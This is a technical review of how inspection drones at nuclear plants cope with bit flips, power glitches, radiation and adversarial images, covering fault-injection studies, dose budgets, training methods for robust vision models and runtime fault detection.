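A wrong number inside a drone's software may have no effect on the flight, because later steps can correct it. *MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) tested this in simulation by injecting faults into the software that a drone uses to map its surroundings, plan a path and follow it. For each software component, the study compared 100 flights that each had a single bit flip with 100 flights without faults.

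Flights took up to 57.3% longer, and the success rate fell by up to 8%. Indoor drones have little battery to spare. A planned five-minute flight could take almost 7.9 minutes, nearly all of the eight minutes available to the pilot at Sellafield. One hundred flights is a small sample. If the success rate fell from 95% to 87%, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 8 points either way.

Hsiao and colleagues (2021) then injected 300 faults in each of four simulated environments, divided equally among perception, planning and control.

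| Environment | Successful flights without a fault | Successful flights with one bit flip |
|---|---|---|
| Farm, almost free of obstacles | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Factory | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Dense obstacles | 85.0% | 75.3% |

A cramped plant room probably resembles the dense environment more than the farm. In the dense environment, the drone failed in 15% of flights even without a fault, and the longest successful flight with a fault took 93.3% more time than normal. Plant operators would therefore have to improve the basic navigation before they could learn much from a fault test. The same researchers developed ways to detect such faults and recover in flight.

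### Why perception came out as the least critical stage

Hsiao and colleagues (2021) concluded that the perception stage was less critical than planning and control. The simulated drone represented its surroundings as a grid of small cubes, each marked occupied or free. If a bit flip marked one cube of a wall as free, the surrounding cubes were still marked occupied, so the drone avoided the wall. A flip in a planned waypoint or a speed command had no such backup and could send the drone off course.

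Even this perception stage had a critical part, the check for approaching collisions, where one wrong value could trigger unnecessary replanning or let the drone hit something. An error in the estimated time to collision did much more harm than an error in the list of future collisions.

The ranking does not show how critical a neural network is, because the simulated perception stage built maps from distance measurements, and a neural network may have no equivalent of the neighbouring cubes. Hsiao and colleagues (2021) also left out faults in memory, where a network's weights are stored, because computers like the ones they had in mind usually have error-correcting memory. Such memory stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flip. A plant should check whether its drone's companion computer has it.

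The study also scored the flight rather than the inspection, so a drone that missed every crack but returned on time would count as a success. Most of the simulations used a 165-watt desktop processor as the companion computer, although a small processor that a drone could carry showed a similar pattern of errors.

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) tested a design that relies much more on the network. In their simulator, one network turned each camera image directly into a flight command, with no map or separate planner to correct it. They measured how far the drone flew on average before hitting something, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

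Temporary faults in the input image did little harm because they affected only one frame and neighbouring pixels contain similar information. Faults in the weights did more harm because the network uses the same weights many times across every image. Permanent faults in the values that pass between layers made the task impossible. In a simpler navigation task on a grid, a fault that lasted for one decision had a negligible effect, but one that stayed in memory affected every later decision.

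Networks also differed in which layers were sensitive. Wan and colleagues found that the first two layers were relatively sturdy and the final layer, which chose the command, was the most vulnerable. In the segmentation network from December 2024, the early layers were among the most sensitive because shortcuts carried their output almost directly to the end. A team therefore can't use results from another network to decide which layers to protect.

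Both drone studies were simulations, and neither included a crack detector. Together they suggest that a network's errors matter most when no later step checks its output, as on the drone that uses camera detections to choose its close-ups of insulators.

### From simulated flips to real chips

Flipping bits in a network's weights in software is easy, but it leaves out faults in the circuits that do the arithmetic. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) injects faults into a detailed simulation of an 8-bit AI chip. Engineers can follow an error in the simulation from one storage element to the next and decide which parts to protect, whereas a particle-beam test may show only that the final answer is wrong. However, a simulation covers only the faults and circuits that its designers included.

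Results for one type of chip also may not apply to another. Many studies use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose internal memory sets their circuits. A bit flip in that memory can change the circuit itself, which cannot happen in the same way on a chip with fixed circuits. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which tested a packaged AI accelerator with electromagnetic pulses, warns that fault rates from FPGA studies do not apply directly to such devices.

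For the crack-survey drone, the supplier could start by injecting random bit flips into the installed model and measuring its recall on confirmed cracks. It could then flip bits in the biases and other sensitive parameters to estimate the worst effect of a single fault. For navigation, it should replay whole flights and record the closest distance to an obstacle. If the drone will work in a strong neutron field, a beam test of the actual companion computer makes sense because it tests the processor and memory together.

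Each test result should state whether anyone would have noticed the failure. A network that silently misses cracks after 1 bit flip in 10,000 can be worse than one that misses them after 1 in 1,000 but always produces an error message, because engineers can repeat the flight if they see an error but may otherwise rely on the wrong result for years.

### Power faults in the failsafe logic

A brief disturbance in the power supply can make a processor skip an instruction or read the wrong value. The disturbance can be accidental, for example from a loose connector, or an attacker can cause it and time it to coincide with an important decision.

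In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on PX4's failsafe logic for a lost radio link and for critical and emergency battery levels. In each case, they simulated faults in the software and then disturbed the power supply of a real processor on a bench.

In the emergency-battery case, 1,363 of 26,976 simulated faults, or 5%, changed the outcome in a way the researchers considered exploitable. On the bench, some disturbances reset the processor and others made the failsafe logic select the option to do nothing. The researchers counted some results as successful attacks even though the logic selected the right action and only the accompanying information was wrong. The success rates therefore overstate how often a failsafe would stop working.

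The processor was on a development board, not in a drone. The team removed part of the PX4 software to make the test easier to control, and wired the board so that the disturbance arrived at a known moment. The paper assumes that a real attacker would intercept the flight controller before delivery and hide a small device inside it. The researchers did not build this device or disturb a drone in flight.

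They studied the possible consequences in a separate flight simulation, with the failsafe action forced to "none". After losing the radio link or reaching a critical battery level, the drone held its position instead of returning. It still landed at the emergency battery level, apparently because another part of the flight software ordered the landing, so one failed decision did not disable every protection.

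At a power plant, a drone that hovers until its battery is nearly empty and then lands could come down on live equipment. Plant operators should therefore consider where the drone would be when a delayed failsafe acts.

An attack of this kind would be difficult and require physical access, so a low probability in the hazard table seems reasonable. Buying from a supplier that can account for each flight controller, and checking the seals on delivery, would make an implant harder to introduce. Accidental power faults deserve more routine attention. With the propellers removed, engineers can check that every failsafe still works with an ageing battery and after an unexpected restart. They can also look for developing electrical faults in flight logs of supply voltage and processor resets.

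### Three effects of radiation

Radiation can harm a drone in three ways that need different tests. One particle can cause a single-event upset, the total ionizing dose gradually wears out components, and radiation striking the image sensor adds noise to the pictures.

| Effect | What it depends on | Whether it goes away | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-event upset | Number and type of particles | Yes, after the computer rewrites the bit or restarts | A wrong value or a hang |
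| Total ionizing dose | All the radiation absorbed so far | Mostly not | Higher leakage currents, then failure |
| Camera noise | Dose rate at that moment | Mostly, once the drone leaves the area | Bright specks and a false overall brightness |

Gamma rays are the main concern for robots at many nuclear sites because they penetrate deeply. They wear out electronics and disturb cameras, but they seldom flip an ordinary memory bit, because each ray deposits too little energy in one place. Neutrons flip bits much more readily, so a computer that survives a gamma test may still have bit flips near a neutron source.

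If the upset rate calculated for the 8-bit network rose in proportion to the neutron level, a level 10,000 times the natural background would cause about one upset every 20 hours, or about one in every 200 six-minute flights. The figure of 10,000 is hypothetical, and a plant would need to measure its own neutron field.

### Gamma tests of a robot's camera

Khanam, Aslam and colleagues (2021), in *Gamma-Induced Image Degradation Analysis of Robot Vision Sensor for Autonomous Inspection*, exposed low-cost Raspberry Pi cameras to gamma rays at a laboratory in Cumbria. CARMA, a ground robot that monitored radiation at Sellafield, had used the same type of camera. The researchers took pictures in complete darkness and photographed an illuminated chessboard while the cameras were in the beam.

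Gamma rays release electrons in the sensor, and the camera mistakes this charge for light. In a dark picture, the average false signal grows with exposure time:

$$\mu(t) = \mu_0 + \mu_s\,t$$

where $\mu_0$ is the signal at zero exposure time and $\mu_s$ is the rate at which radiation adds charge. This makes dark rooms especially difficult, because a camera needs a longer exposure to see the wall and collects more false signal in the process. If lamps twice as bright let the camera halve its exposure time, it collects the same amount of real light and half as much radiation-induced charge.

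The team judged images taken at dose rates up to 3 grays per minute good enough for surveillance but unreliable for visual odometry, which calculates a robot's movement from how details shift between pictures. A person can often recognise a pipe despite the specks in an image, but software that tracks small details may follow the specks instead.

A remote pilot might therefore still be able to fly a drone by video after its automatic navigation had failed. Such a failure is more serious for a drone than for CARMA, because a ground robot can stop when it loses its position, while a drone has to keep flying and would drift unless another sensor took over. A lidar could help, though it would need its own radiation test.

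The experiment did not include cracks, and noise could hide a fine crack even in an image clear enough for surveillance. The team also switched off the camera's automatic gain, which adjusts brightness, so a drone with automatic settings might behave differently. Plant operators could test their own camera by photographing a card with thin lines of known width at several dose rates and recording the thinnest line their model detects.

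In earlier tests, the researchers found that the Raspberry Pi camera degraded less than two other inexpensive cameras. They attributed this to the smaller sensitive volume of its pixels. They kept the computer that controlled the camera outside the beam, at the end of a two-metre cable. Their results therefore do not apply to a drone's companion computer, which would receive about the same dose as its camera.

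### A dose budget

An operator can use a dose budget to decide when to retire a drone or replace its parts. If a component tolerates a total dose $D$, the safety factor is $k$, the dose rate is $R$ and each flight lasts time $t$, the number of flights is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{D}{k\,R\,t} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that the weakest component tolerates 100 grays and the plant applies a safety factor of 2, so it allows 50 grays. A six-minute flight at 8 grays per hour adds 0.8 grays. The drone can then make 62 flights, because the budget runs out during the sixty-third.

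The table applies the same illustrative tolerance, safety factor and flight time to several dose rates. Khanam and colleagues cite the three site measurements.

| Location or condition | Dose rate | Dose per flight | Flights allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, early field reports | 0.0011 Gy/min | 0.0066 Gy | 7,575 |
| Worked example | 8 Gy/h | 0.8 Gy | 62 |
| Camera test at 3 Gy/min | 3 Gy/min | 18 Gy | 2 |
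| Close to Chernobyl's damaged core, just after the accident | 5 Gy/min | 30 Gy | 1 |
| Inside a damaged Fukushima reactor, 2017 | About 9 Gy/min | 54 Gy | 0 |

The limiting effect depends on the dose rate at the site. At 3 grays per minute, this drone could tolerate the total dose from two flights, but its camera might already be too noisy to navigate. At 8 grays per hour, about a twentieth of that rate, accumulated radiation damage over many flights may be the greater problem.

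Published radiation figures for commercial drones need careful reading. Flyability's claim for its first Elios, ten-minute periods at 8 sieverts per hour, comes from a trade report, not an independent measurement. For gamma rays, one sievert corresponds to roughly one gray, so each period would add about 1.3 grays. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only single short exposures and doesn't show that the drone could make 62 flights. Later Elios models would need a new test because their cameras and computers may differ.

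The dose budget should be based on the least radiation-tolerant part that the mission needs. If the camera tolerates 30 grays instead of 100, the same calculation gives 18 flights before the plant has to replace it. The drone may still fly well at that point, so pilots would have no obvious reason to stop using it. The test chart in the crack survey's hazard table would help them notice that the camera was losing fine detail.

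Individual components also vary in how much radiation they tolerate. Suppose the tolerance of one type of computer is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 grays and a standard deviation of 20. About 0.6% of these computers would fail before reaching 50 grays. If a drone depended on three of them, the chance of at least one failing that early would be about 1.9%. Parts from the same batch may also share a weakness, so replacing one with another may not help.

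Dose depends on the route as well as the number of flights. The dose rate from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so a source that produces 8 grays per hour at one metre produces 0.5 at four metres. If the drone spends one minute at one metre and five minutes at four, it absorbs 0.175 grays, compared with 0.8 if it spends all six minutes at one metre. The budget would then allow 285 flights. Shortening the time spent close to the source can therefore extend the drone's life more than shortening the whole flight.

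A plant should record the measured radiation dose from each flight instead of only counting flights. The drone also absorbs radiation while it waits in the area with its power off, or if radioactive dust sticks to it. Each replaceable camera and computer needs its own record, because parts can move between drones. Comparing these records with the site's radiation map can reveal a faulty dosimeter, an unrecorded flight or a falsified entry before a worn camera goes back into use.

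## Training and designing the vision model to withstand disturbance

When a vision model fails a test with printed patterns or flipped bits, its developer can train it differently or change its structure. Many published defences are designed for a server with plenty of power and memory, but a drone's companion computer runs on the flight battery and has only a fraction of a second to process each picture.

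### What fits on the drone

Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient, Robust, and Adaptive Object Detection in UAV Imagery*, worked out a computing budget for small drones that use the kind of processor found in phones. To handle more than 10 pictures a second on four fast processor cores, a detector can spend at most 8 to 10 billion arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) on each picture. The frame rate is roughly

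$$F \approx \frac{S}{C}$$

where $S$ is the number of operations the computer completes per second and $C$ the number it needs per picture. Their ordinary detector needs 9.6 GFLOPs and runs at 10.6 pictures a second, so $S$ is about 100 GFLOPs per second. An ensemble of three such detectors, which vote on each picture, would manage about 3.5 pictures a second and need three times the memory. A drone flying at 2 metres per second would then move 57 centimetres between pictures instead of 19.

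Diffusion purification is even slower. It adds noise to a picture to drown out an attacker's changes, then uses a generative model to remove the noise, often in hundreds of steps. *Multi-Partner Project* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version from GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI for drones, vehicles and 5G networks that runs until September 2027. This version uses fewer steps and a generative model that is more than 85% smaller, which made purification up to 60 times faster, including on a small onboard computer. Against attacks designed to get past the defence, its accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 55.7% for the standard method. The paper gives no frame rate, but if the standard method took 30 seconds per picture, the faster one would still take at least half a second.

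These limits matter for networks that steer the drone or choose its close-ups. Crack detectors that run after landing can use an office computer and spend minutes on each picture, so their developers can consider ensembles and purification. They would first have to check that purification doesn't erase hairline cracks along with the noise.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training. The aim is to find the weights $w$ that solve

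$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $y$ the correct answer and $f_w(x+\delta)$ the model's answer after an attacker changes the picture by $\delta$. The loss $L$ grows as the answer gets worse, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each batch of pictures, the training software searches for the changes that raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the loss on the changed pictures. Each batch needs a new search because the previous batch changed the weights.

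If each search for an adversarial example takes ten steps, adversarial training needs about 11 times as much computing as ordinary training, but the finished model runs as fast as before. Savva and colleagues warn that defences against adversarial attacks can reduce accuracy on unmanipulated pictures. Plant operators should therefore compare the model's recall on unmanipulated pictures of cracks before and after adversarial training.

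The model learns to resist changes like those in $\Delta$ but may still fail against others. Developers often limit $\Delta$ to tiny changes to each pixel, which excludes adversarial patches. To protect a crack detector from patches, the developer has to include printable patterns in $\Delta$ as they would appear at the drone's distances and angles.

### Training with structured noise

Adding random patterns to the training pictures takes less computation than searching for the patterns that most disrupt the model. Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) used three kinds: Perlin noise, which varies smoothly like uneven light; Gabor noise, which forms stripes like the shadow of a fence; and Worley noise, which forms cells like stonework or a cracked surface. The patterns changed the brightness by 3 to 8% of its full range, and the software generated new ones at least once per batch.

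Training on images with added noise prepares the model for shadows, textures and poor light without adding computation in flight, but it offers less assurance against deliberate attacks. Teams should be careful about using the same method for crack detection, because Worley noise can resemble cracks. Adding it to images labelled "sound" may teach the model to ignore real cracks.

Adding a second camera can also improve detection in noisy pictures. Savva and colleagues combined an ordinary camera with an infrared one to detect vehicles from drones, and used the infrared result wherever the two detections overlapped by more than half. This raised mAP from 0.40 to 0.53 on clean pictures and from 0.16 to 0.21 on noisy ones. Noise reduced mAP by about 60% with or without the infrared camera, so the second camera improved detection generally but did not make it less sensitive to noise. The method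 also requires running a second detector. GuardAI plans to test its defences against patches, altered video and jamming on drones that monitor infrastructure, but the paper reports no results from that trial.

### Limiting activations and protecting sensitive weights

An activation is a number that one layer of a network passes to the next. A flipped exponent bit can turn an ordinary weight into about $10^{37}$, and the resulting activation can swamp every later layer. A function called LeakyReLU6, which the 2026 detector uses, caps activations at 6:

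$$y = \min\big(\max(x, \alpha x),\, 6\big)$$

where $x$ is the incoming value and $\alpha$ a small positive number. An input of 3 remains 3, and an input of $10^{37}$ becomes 6. The cap needs very little computing, although the developer has to train the network with it in place.

The formula has no lower limit. If the flipped weight produces an input of $-10^{37}$ and $\alpha$ is 0.02, the layer still passes on $-2 \times 10^{35}$. Protection in both directions requires a second limit. The cap also doesn't protect the biases of the last layer, because the network adds them after the last cap. A single flip in these biases made a segmentation network lose a whole class.

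Such parameters need separate protection. The developer can store three copies of each and use the value on which at least two agree. Protecting 1% of a network this way increases its memory use by 2%, while tripling the whole network increases it by 200%. The computer also has to compare the copies regularly. This method works well against random bit flips, but less well against an attacker who can change all three copies.

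In *Model and Method for Providing Resilience to Resource-Constrained AI-System*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and Semenov (2024) found sensitive weights by calculating how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. During training, they flipped bits in the weights with the largest effects so that the network learned to work despite the damage. The ranking is quick to compute, but a low-ranked weight can still be dangerous because flipping a high exponent bit is a large change. Bit-flip tests on the installed model provide a better ranking.

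Retraining can also repair some of the damage to a network. In *Model and Training Method of the Resilient Image Classifier*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2022) stored 128 diagnostic pictures and the network's normal loss on them. When the loss changed by more than 0.01, the software retrained the network on those pictures. The software detected the injected faults in every experiment, and at higher fault rates the retraining recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. A drone with an intact copy of the model in storage should reload that copy instead, because this restores all the lost accuracy and keeps the approved weights.

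### Falling back to a coarser label

The 2022 classifier can also give a less specific answer when it is unsure. It represents each picture as a list of $N$ numbers and each class as a typical list, called a prototype. Its confidence that a picture belongs to class $k$ is

$$\mu_k = 1 - \frac{d_k}{N r_k}$$

where $d_k$ is the squared distance between the picture and the prototype, and $r_k$ sets how far the class extends. With $N = 64$ and $r_k = 0.25$, a distance of 2 gives a confidence of 0.875 and a distance of 6 gives 0.625. The researchers required at least 0.8. Below that, the software tries a broader class, and if that also falls short, it refuses to decide and asks a person to label the picture.

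The tests used CIFAR, two collections of tiny photographs in which specific classes such as "cat" and "dog" belong to broader ones such as "animal". Predictions of the broader classes withstood bit flips and attacks better, partly because the task is easier. One of the collections has ten specific classes but only two broad ones. As attacks grew stronger, the classifier mostly declined to classify more pictures rather than misclassifying more.

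If the model refuses 50 of 1,000 pictures in clean conditions and 300 in glare, engineers have 250 more pictures to examine. The software must send refused pictures for review rather than record them as "no defect found", or recall will fall without anyone noticing. When a navigation network refuses a picture, the drone loses a position measurement.

Falling back to a broader class helps only if that class leads to a safe action. An engineer will investigate a "damaged insulator" whether the cause was a crack or a burn. But if a classifier labels a cracked wall as sound with high confidence, it will neither fall back nor abstain. For a crack survey, the developer could group fine cracks with harmless surface marks under "irregular surface" and have engineers check everything in that class.

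### Adapting the model during flight

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without labels from people. It addresses conditions that the training pictures did not cover, such as a new camera or unfamiliar light. When the 2026 detector is very uncertain, its software makes several altered copies of the picture and averages the model's answers:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p^{(b)}, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c} \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

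Here $B$ is the number of copies, $p^{(b)}$ is the class probabilities for copy $b$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the average prediction is uncertain. To lower $H$, the software adjusts only the adapters, which are small networks added beside the model's main blocks.

Suppose the model gives "crack" a probability of 0.9 for one copy of an image and 0.3 for another. The average is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67. If adaptation brings both probabilities to 0.9, entropy falls to 0.33, but it falls to the same value if both become 0.1. The calculation measures agreement, whether or not the answer is right.

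Most of an image is background, so the detector gives more weight to areas where it already finds some sign of an object. Adaptation can therefore strengthen a weak detection, but it will do little for a crack the model has missed completely.

In *Resilience-aware MLOps for resource-constrained AI-system* (2024), Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues from the same Ukrainian university group measured the effect on damaged networks. They froze a small image network, added adapters and tested it on CIFAR. Test-time adaptation raised accuracy from 86.0% to 92.0% in the first test with injected bit flips, and from 80.5% to 85.0% in the first test with attacked pictures. People had already labelled the most uncertain 10% of an earlier set of pictures for retraining, so these results don't show how a drone would perform without human help. Later tests are harder to interpret, because eight accuracies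 in the table for attacks are identical to those in the table for bit flips, which suggests a copying error.

### A gated detector tested on vehicles

Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods and saved computing with gates. Their detector uses a small vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into squares and processes them through a series of blocks. Before each block, a tiny network decides whether this picture needs it:

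$$z_k = z_{k-1} + g_k\, f_k(z_{k-1})$$

where $z_{k-1}$ is the input to block $k$, $f_k$ the block's calculation and $g_k$ the gate, which is 1 or 0 in use. If the gate is 0, the computer skips the block and passes its input on. A penalty during training steers the gates towards running each block about half the time, and random noise keeps them from settling on always or never. The gates themselves add about 0.015% to the computing.

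The researchers trained and tested the detector on VEDAI, a dataset of aerial vehicle images. To measure the effect of unfamiliar conditions, they also trained it on VisDrone, another aerial dataset, and tested it on VEDAI. The computing loads and frame rates in the table come from the first test and hardly changed in the second.

| Detector | mAP, same dataset | mAP, new dataset | GFLOPs per picture | Pictures per second |
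|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.74 | 0.54 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Gated | 0.77 | 0.57 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| Gated, with adaptation | 0.79 | 0.60 | 5.3 | 17.0 |
| Static, with noise training | 0.77 | 0.58 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Gated, with noise training | 0.80 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 17.3 |
| Gated, with noise training and adaptation | 0.82 | 0.66 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

On the new dataset, noise training, gates and adaptation, applied in that order, each added 0.04, raising the score from 0.54 to 0.66. The best detector still lost 0.16 when the dataset changed, compared with 0.20 for the static one. It already had about two-thirds of its advantage on familiar images, so the improvement mostly reflects a better detector and only partly a smaller loss when conditions change.

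The paper gives an uncertainty of about 0.01 in mAP and half a frame per second, and describes its figures as most likely estimates for the target hardware. It lists resistance to corrupted weights as an aim but reports no results with bit flips, with adversarial patches or with an attacker who knows about the gates and the adaptation. The study adds noise only in training. For infrastructure inspection, it is useful evidence that a better detector can fit on a small computer, but it reports no recall for cracks, and the researchers say that field trials are still to come.

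Average frame rates can also hide slow moments. If a difficult scene opened every gate, the detector would need about as much computing as the static version and drop to roughly 10 pictures a second. In the 2022 experiments, a classifier that skipped its later layers on easy pictures took longer as attacks grew stronger and faults more frequent. Adaptation could slow the detector further. If adapting to one picture took as much computing as processing eight ordinary ones, the average increase of 6% would mean the detector adapted to fewer than one picture in a hundred. When a drone enters a dark room, the detector might try to adapt to every picture and fall to about two a second. A team should therefore measure the longest delay under these conditions, because the drone's position estimate drifts during the delay.

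### What a 24% gain in resilience measures

Moskalenko, Kharchenko and Semenov trained networks to cope with both faults and attacks. They used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly. In each round, the software picked one kind of disturbance, such as bit flips, manipulated images or a new task. The software let the network adapt for a few steps, then changed the starting weights to improve the result. It did not mix disturbances within a round. *Resilience-aware MLOps* explains that an attack designed for a network may no longer suit it once bit flips have changed its weights.

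The researchers scored each network with an index of resilience:

$$R = \frac{1}{P_0\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t$$

where $P_0$ is accuracy before the disturbance and $P_t$ accuracy after adaptation step $t$ of $T$. If accuracy stays at its original level throughout, $R$ is 1. A network that starts at 90%, drops to 60% and recovers steadily to 90% scores about 0.83. So does one that drops to 75% and stays there. For a drone beside a live wire, the deeper drop may be worse, while for a long survey the permanent loss may matter more, and $R$ cannot distinguish the two.

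The table shows $R$ for networks that run about 60% of their blocks. This setting gave the best results overall and reduced computation by more than 30%.

| Network and disturbance | Ordinary training | Training with that disturbance | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, bit flips | 0.791 | 0.953 | 0.988 |
| Transformer, bit flips | 0.788 | 0.949 | 0.979 |
| Convolutional, attack | 0.784 | 0.853 | 0.917 |
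| Transformer, attack | 0.759 | 0.844 | 0.923 |

The paper reports gains under bit flips of 24% for the convolutional network and 19.7% for the transformer, but the table gives about 25% and 24%. The figure of 19.7 matches the convolutional network's difference in index points ($0.988 - 0.791 = 0.197$), so the researchers may have mixed up two calculations. The reported gains under attack, 16.9% and 21.6%, agree with the table.

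Accuracy rose by only 3.3 to 5.7%, so the 24% figure does not mean that the network recognised 24% more objects. The conventional convolutional network reached 87.0% accuracy under bit flips, but if it started at 87%, its $R$ of 0.791 implies an average of about 69% during adaptation. The reported accuracy therefore probably describes the network after it had adapted, and most of the gain in $R$ came from avoiding the early drop.

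Simpler training achieved much of this improvement. For the convolutional network, training with bit flips produced 82% of the total gain under bit flips, and training with attacks produced about half of the gain under attack. An earlier paper, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Resilience Optimization of Artificial Intelligence System* (2023), found that meta-learning improved resilience by about 5% over either kind of training but needed more iterations. A supplier with a limited budget could reasonably start with the simpler methods. Capping activations also raised $R$ by 0.026 to 0.039 under faults and attacks compared with a standard uncapped function.

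The number of bit flips in these tests is unclear. The 2024 paper gives the fault rate as 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another, and describes it as a share of the weights. In the group's other papers, the rate is the share of tensors (blocks of many weights) that each receive one flip. In a network with 300 tensors and 2 million weights, a rate of 0.1 could mean 30 flips or 200,000. Either is far more than ordinary background radiation would cause, so the results concern failing memory or a deliberate attack. The attack test used a search that did not need the network's weights, and an attacker who had them might do better.

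Most of the recovery also depended on labels, which a drone in flight does not have. $R$ fell by about 10 to 12% when the networks adapted without labels, but by only 2 to 3% when they adapted with labels alone. All the images came from CIFAR, so the experiment supports the training method but does not show how well a drone would find cracks after a fault.

### When compression weakens the model

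Shrinking a model to fit the drone's limited onboard resources can undo some of the hardening. Savva and colleagues, citing two other studies, say that adversarial training becomes much less effective when weights are converted from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. Yet the same conversion made a segmentation network less vulnerable to random bit flips, so it could improve a model's tolerance of faults while weakening its resistance to attacks.

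Skipping blocks saves computing but not memory, because the computer still stores every block, and all the weights remain exposed to bit flips. In tests by Moskalenko, Kharchenko and Semenov, moderate skipping slightly improved resilience, perhaps because the gates switched off vulnerable blocks, but heavy skipping reduced it. When the convolutional network went from running 60% of its blocks to 20%, accuracy under bit flips fell from 87.0% to 75.4% with ordinary training, but only from 89.9% to 87.9% with meta-learning. Hardening a model before shrinking it can thus preserve some of its resilience.

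The developer can also include compression in the training by searching for attacks on the 8-bit version and adjusting the weights until that version resists them. Many small drones have a separate AI chip that works best with fixed networks. Gates are hard to run on such chips, so the 2026 study used only ordinary processor cores. A buyer should therefore compare the gated detector with a fixed one on the drone's AI chip before accepting the added complexity.

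### Adaptation after approval

A model that adapts in flight is no longer the one the plant tested. The hash the drone logs at take-off does not identify the adapters it uses at landing, so if the model misses a crack, engineers may be unable to reproduce the error. Nuclear and aviation rules that require a review of modifications are also hard to apply to a model that changes several times during a flight.

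An attacker could exploit the adaptation without tampering with any labels. Entropy falls whenever the altered copies of a picture produce the same answer, so a pattern that makes the model confidently give the same wrong answer for every copy could push the adapters towards that error. The effect could carry over to later pictures, as it did in the FIRA simulations of drones that learned from marked objects. The Moskalenko group tested attacks on its models but not attempts to steer their adaptation, so the size of this risk is unknown.

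Supporters of adaptation can reply that the original weights stay frozen and that developers can bound the changes to the adapters:

$$\lVert a_t - a_0 \rVert \le \rho$$

where $a_0$ is the approved set of adapter weights, $a_t$ the current set and $\rho$ the largest permitted distance. The software should measure from the approved set and not from the previous update. If it only limited each update to 1%, 70 updates in the same direction could double a weight. Even a firm bound on the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in the answers, so the developer has to test the model at the edge of the permitted range.

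Rollback limits the damage further. After each update, the drone can run the model on stored pictures of known cracks and restore the approved adapters if recall falls. Checking 30 pictures at 17 a second takes about two seconds. A fall in recall from 0.95 to 0.60 would reduce the expected number of cracks found from 28.5 to 18, which the software could easily detect. A change that affects only pictures containing the attacker's pattern would pass this check, so the drone should also save every version of the adapters for later inspection. If uncertainty stays high after adaptation, *Resilience-aware MLOps* recommends handing the decision to a person.

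A stricter option is to prepare several sets of adapters before the flight, for example for dust, low light and wet surfaces, and let the drone choose only among them. Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method for their gates, where the drone selects ready-made smaller networks in flight, although their reason is compatibility with AI chips. An attacker might still trigger the wrong choice, so the plant would have to test every set under every condition. Four sets and four conditions would require 16 tests, which is feasible, whereas nobody can test every model that free adaptation might produce. A crack detector that works from stored pictures does not need to adapt in flight.

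## Detecting failure in flight and falling back safely

Hardening makes failures in perception rarer, but a drone still has to notice the remaining ones before it hits something. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the software chooses a failsafe and starts it. Detection, decision and response together must take less time than the lead time, which is the interval between the start of a fault and the loss of control:

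$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{lead}}$$

Recovery can take longer if the failsafe has left the drone stable, although the battery still limits it.

### How quickly a sensor fault becomes a loss of control

In *Critical Sensor Failure Analysis for Proactive Mitigation in Secure System-on-Chip for UAVs*, Parmar, Sundar and colleagues measured lead times by connecting a real PX4 flight controller to a simulated drone. While the drone hovered, they fixed one sensor's reading at its maximum or minimum, or removed it. They counted a failure when the drone moved more than 2 metres from its hover point, overturned or made a forced landing.

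| Sensor | Stuck at maximum | Stuck at minimum | No reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | 0.92 s | 0.91 s | 1.56 s |
| Accelerometer | 2.11 s | 1.73 s | 3.22 s |
| GPS | 2.84 s | 5.60 s | 5.62 s |
| Magnetometer (compass) | 112.89 s | No failure | No failure |
| Barometer | No failure | No failure | No failure |

Starting an emergency landing took about 0.35 seconds. In the worst gyroscope case, that leaves 0.56 seconds to detect the fault and choose a response. A pilot who needed a full second to understand an alarm would be too late, so the drone has to respond to this fault automatically.

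A drone inspecting a wall may have less than 2 metres of clearance. If its displacement grew with the cube of time, as position error does with a constant gyroscope error, a drone 1 metre from the wall would reach it after 0.72 seconds. Only 0.37 seconds of that would be available to detect the fault and decide how to respond. Smaller faults allow more time but are harder to detect.

Parmar and colleagues also estimated how fast four published fault detectors would run on a small chip designed for drones. Three needed less than 7 milliseconds per check and had reported accuracies of 87 to 95%. The most accurate, at 96.3%, needed 743 milliseconds, longer than the time available.

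Moving that detector to a powerful companion computer cut its computing time to 0.046 milliseconds, but the flight controller first had to encrypt the sensor data and calculate a code to protect them from tampering, which took almost two seconds. The researchers suggest faster hardware for this step. A team that adds encryption between two onboard computers should therefore remeasure detection time.

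### MAVFI's two detectors

Detecting bit flips in the companion computer requires a different monitor than detecting gyroscope faults does. Hsiao and colleagues (2021) built two detectors for the simulated drone in MAVFI. Both check values passed between perception, planning and control, such as the estimated time to collision, the next waypoint and the commanded speed.

The detectors check how much each value has changed since the previous reading, because a drone can be anywhere in a building but its position should not jump several metres in an instant. To save computation, they use only the sign and exponent bits.

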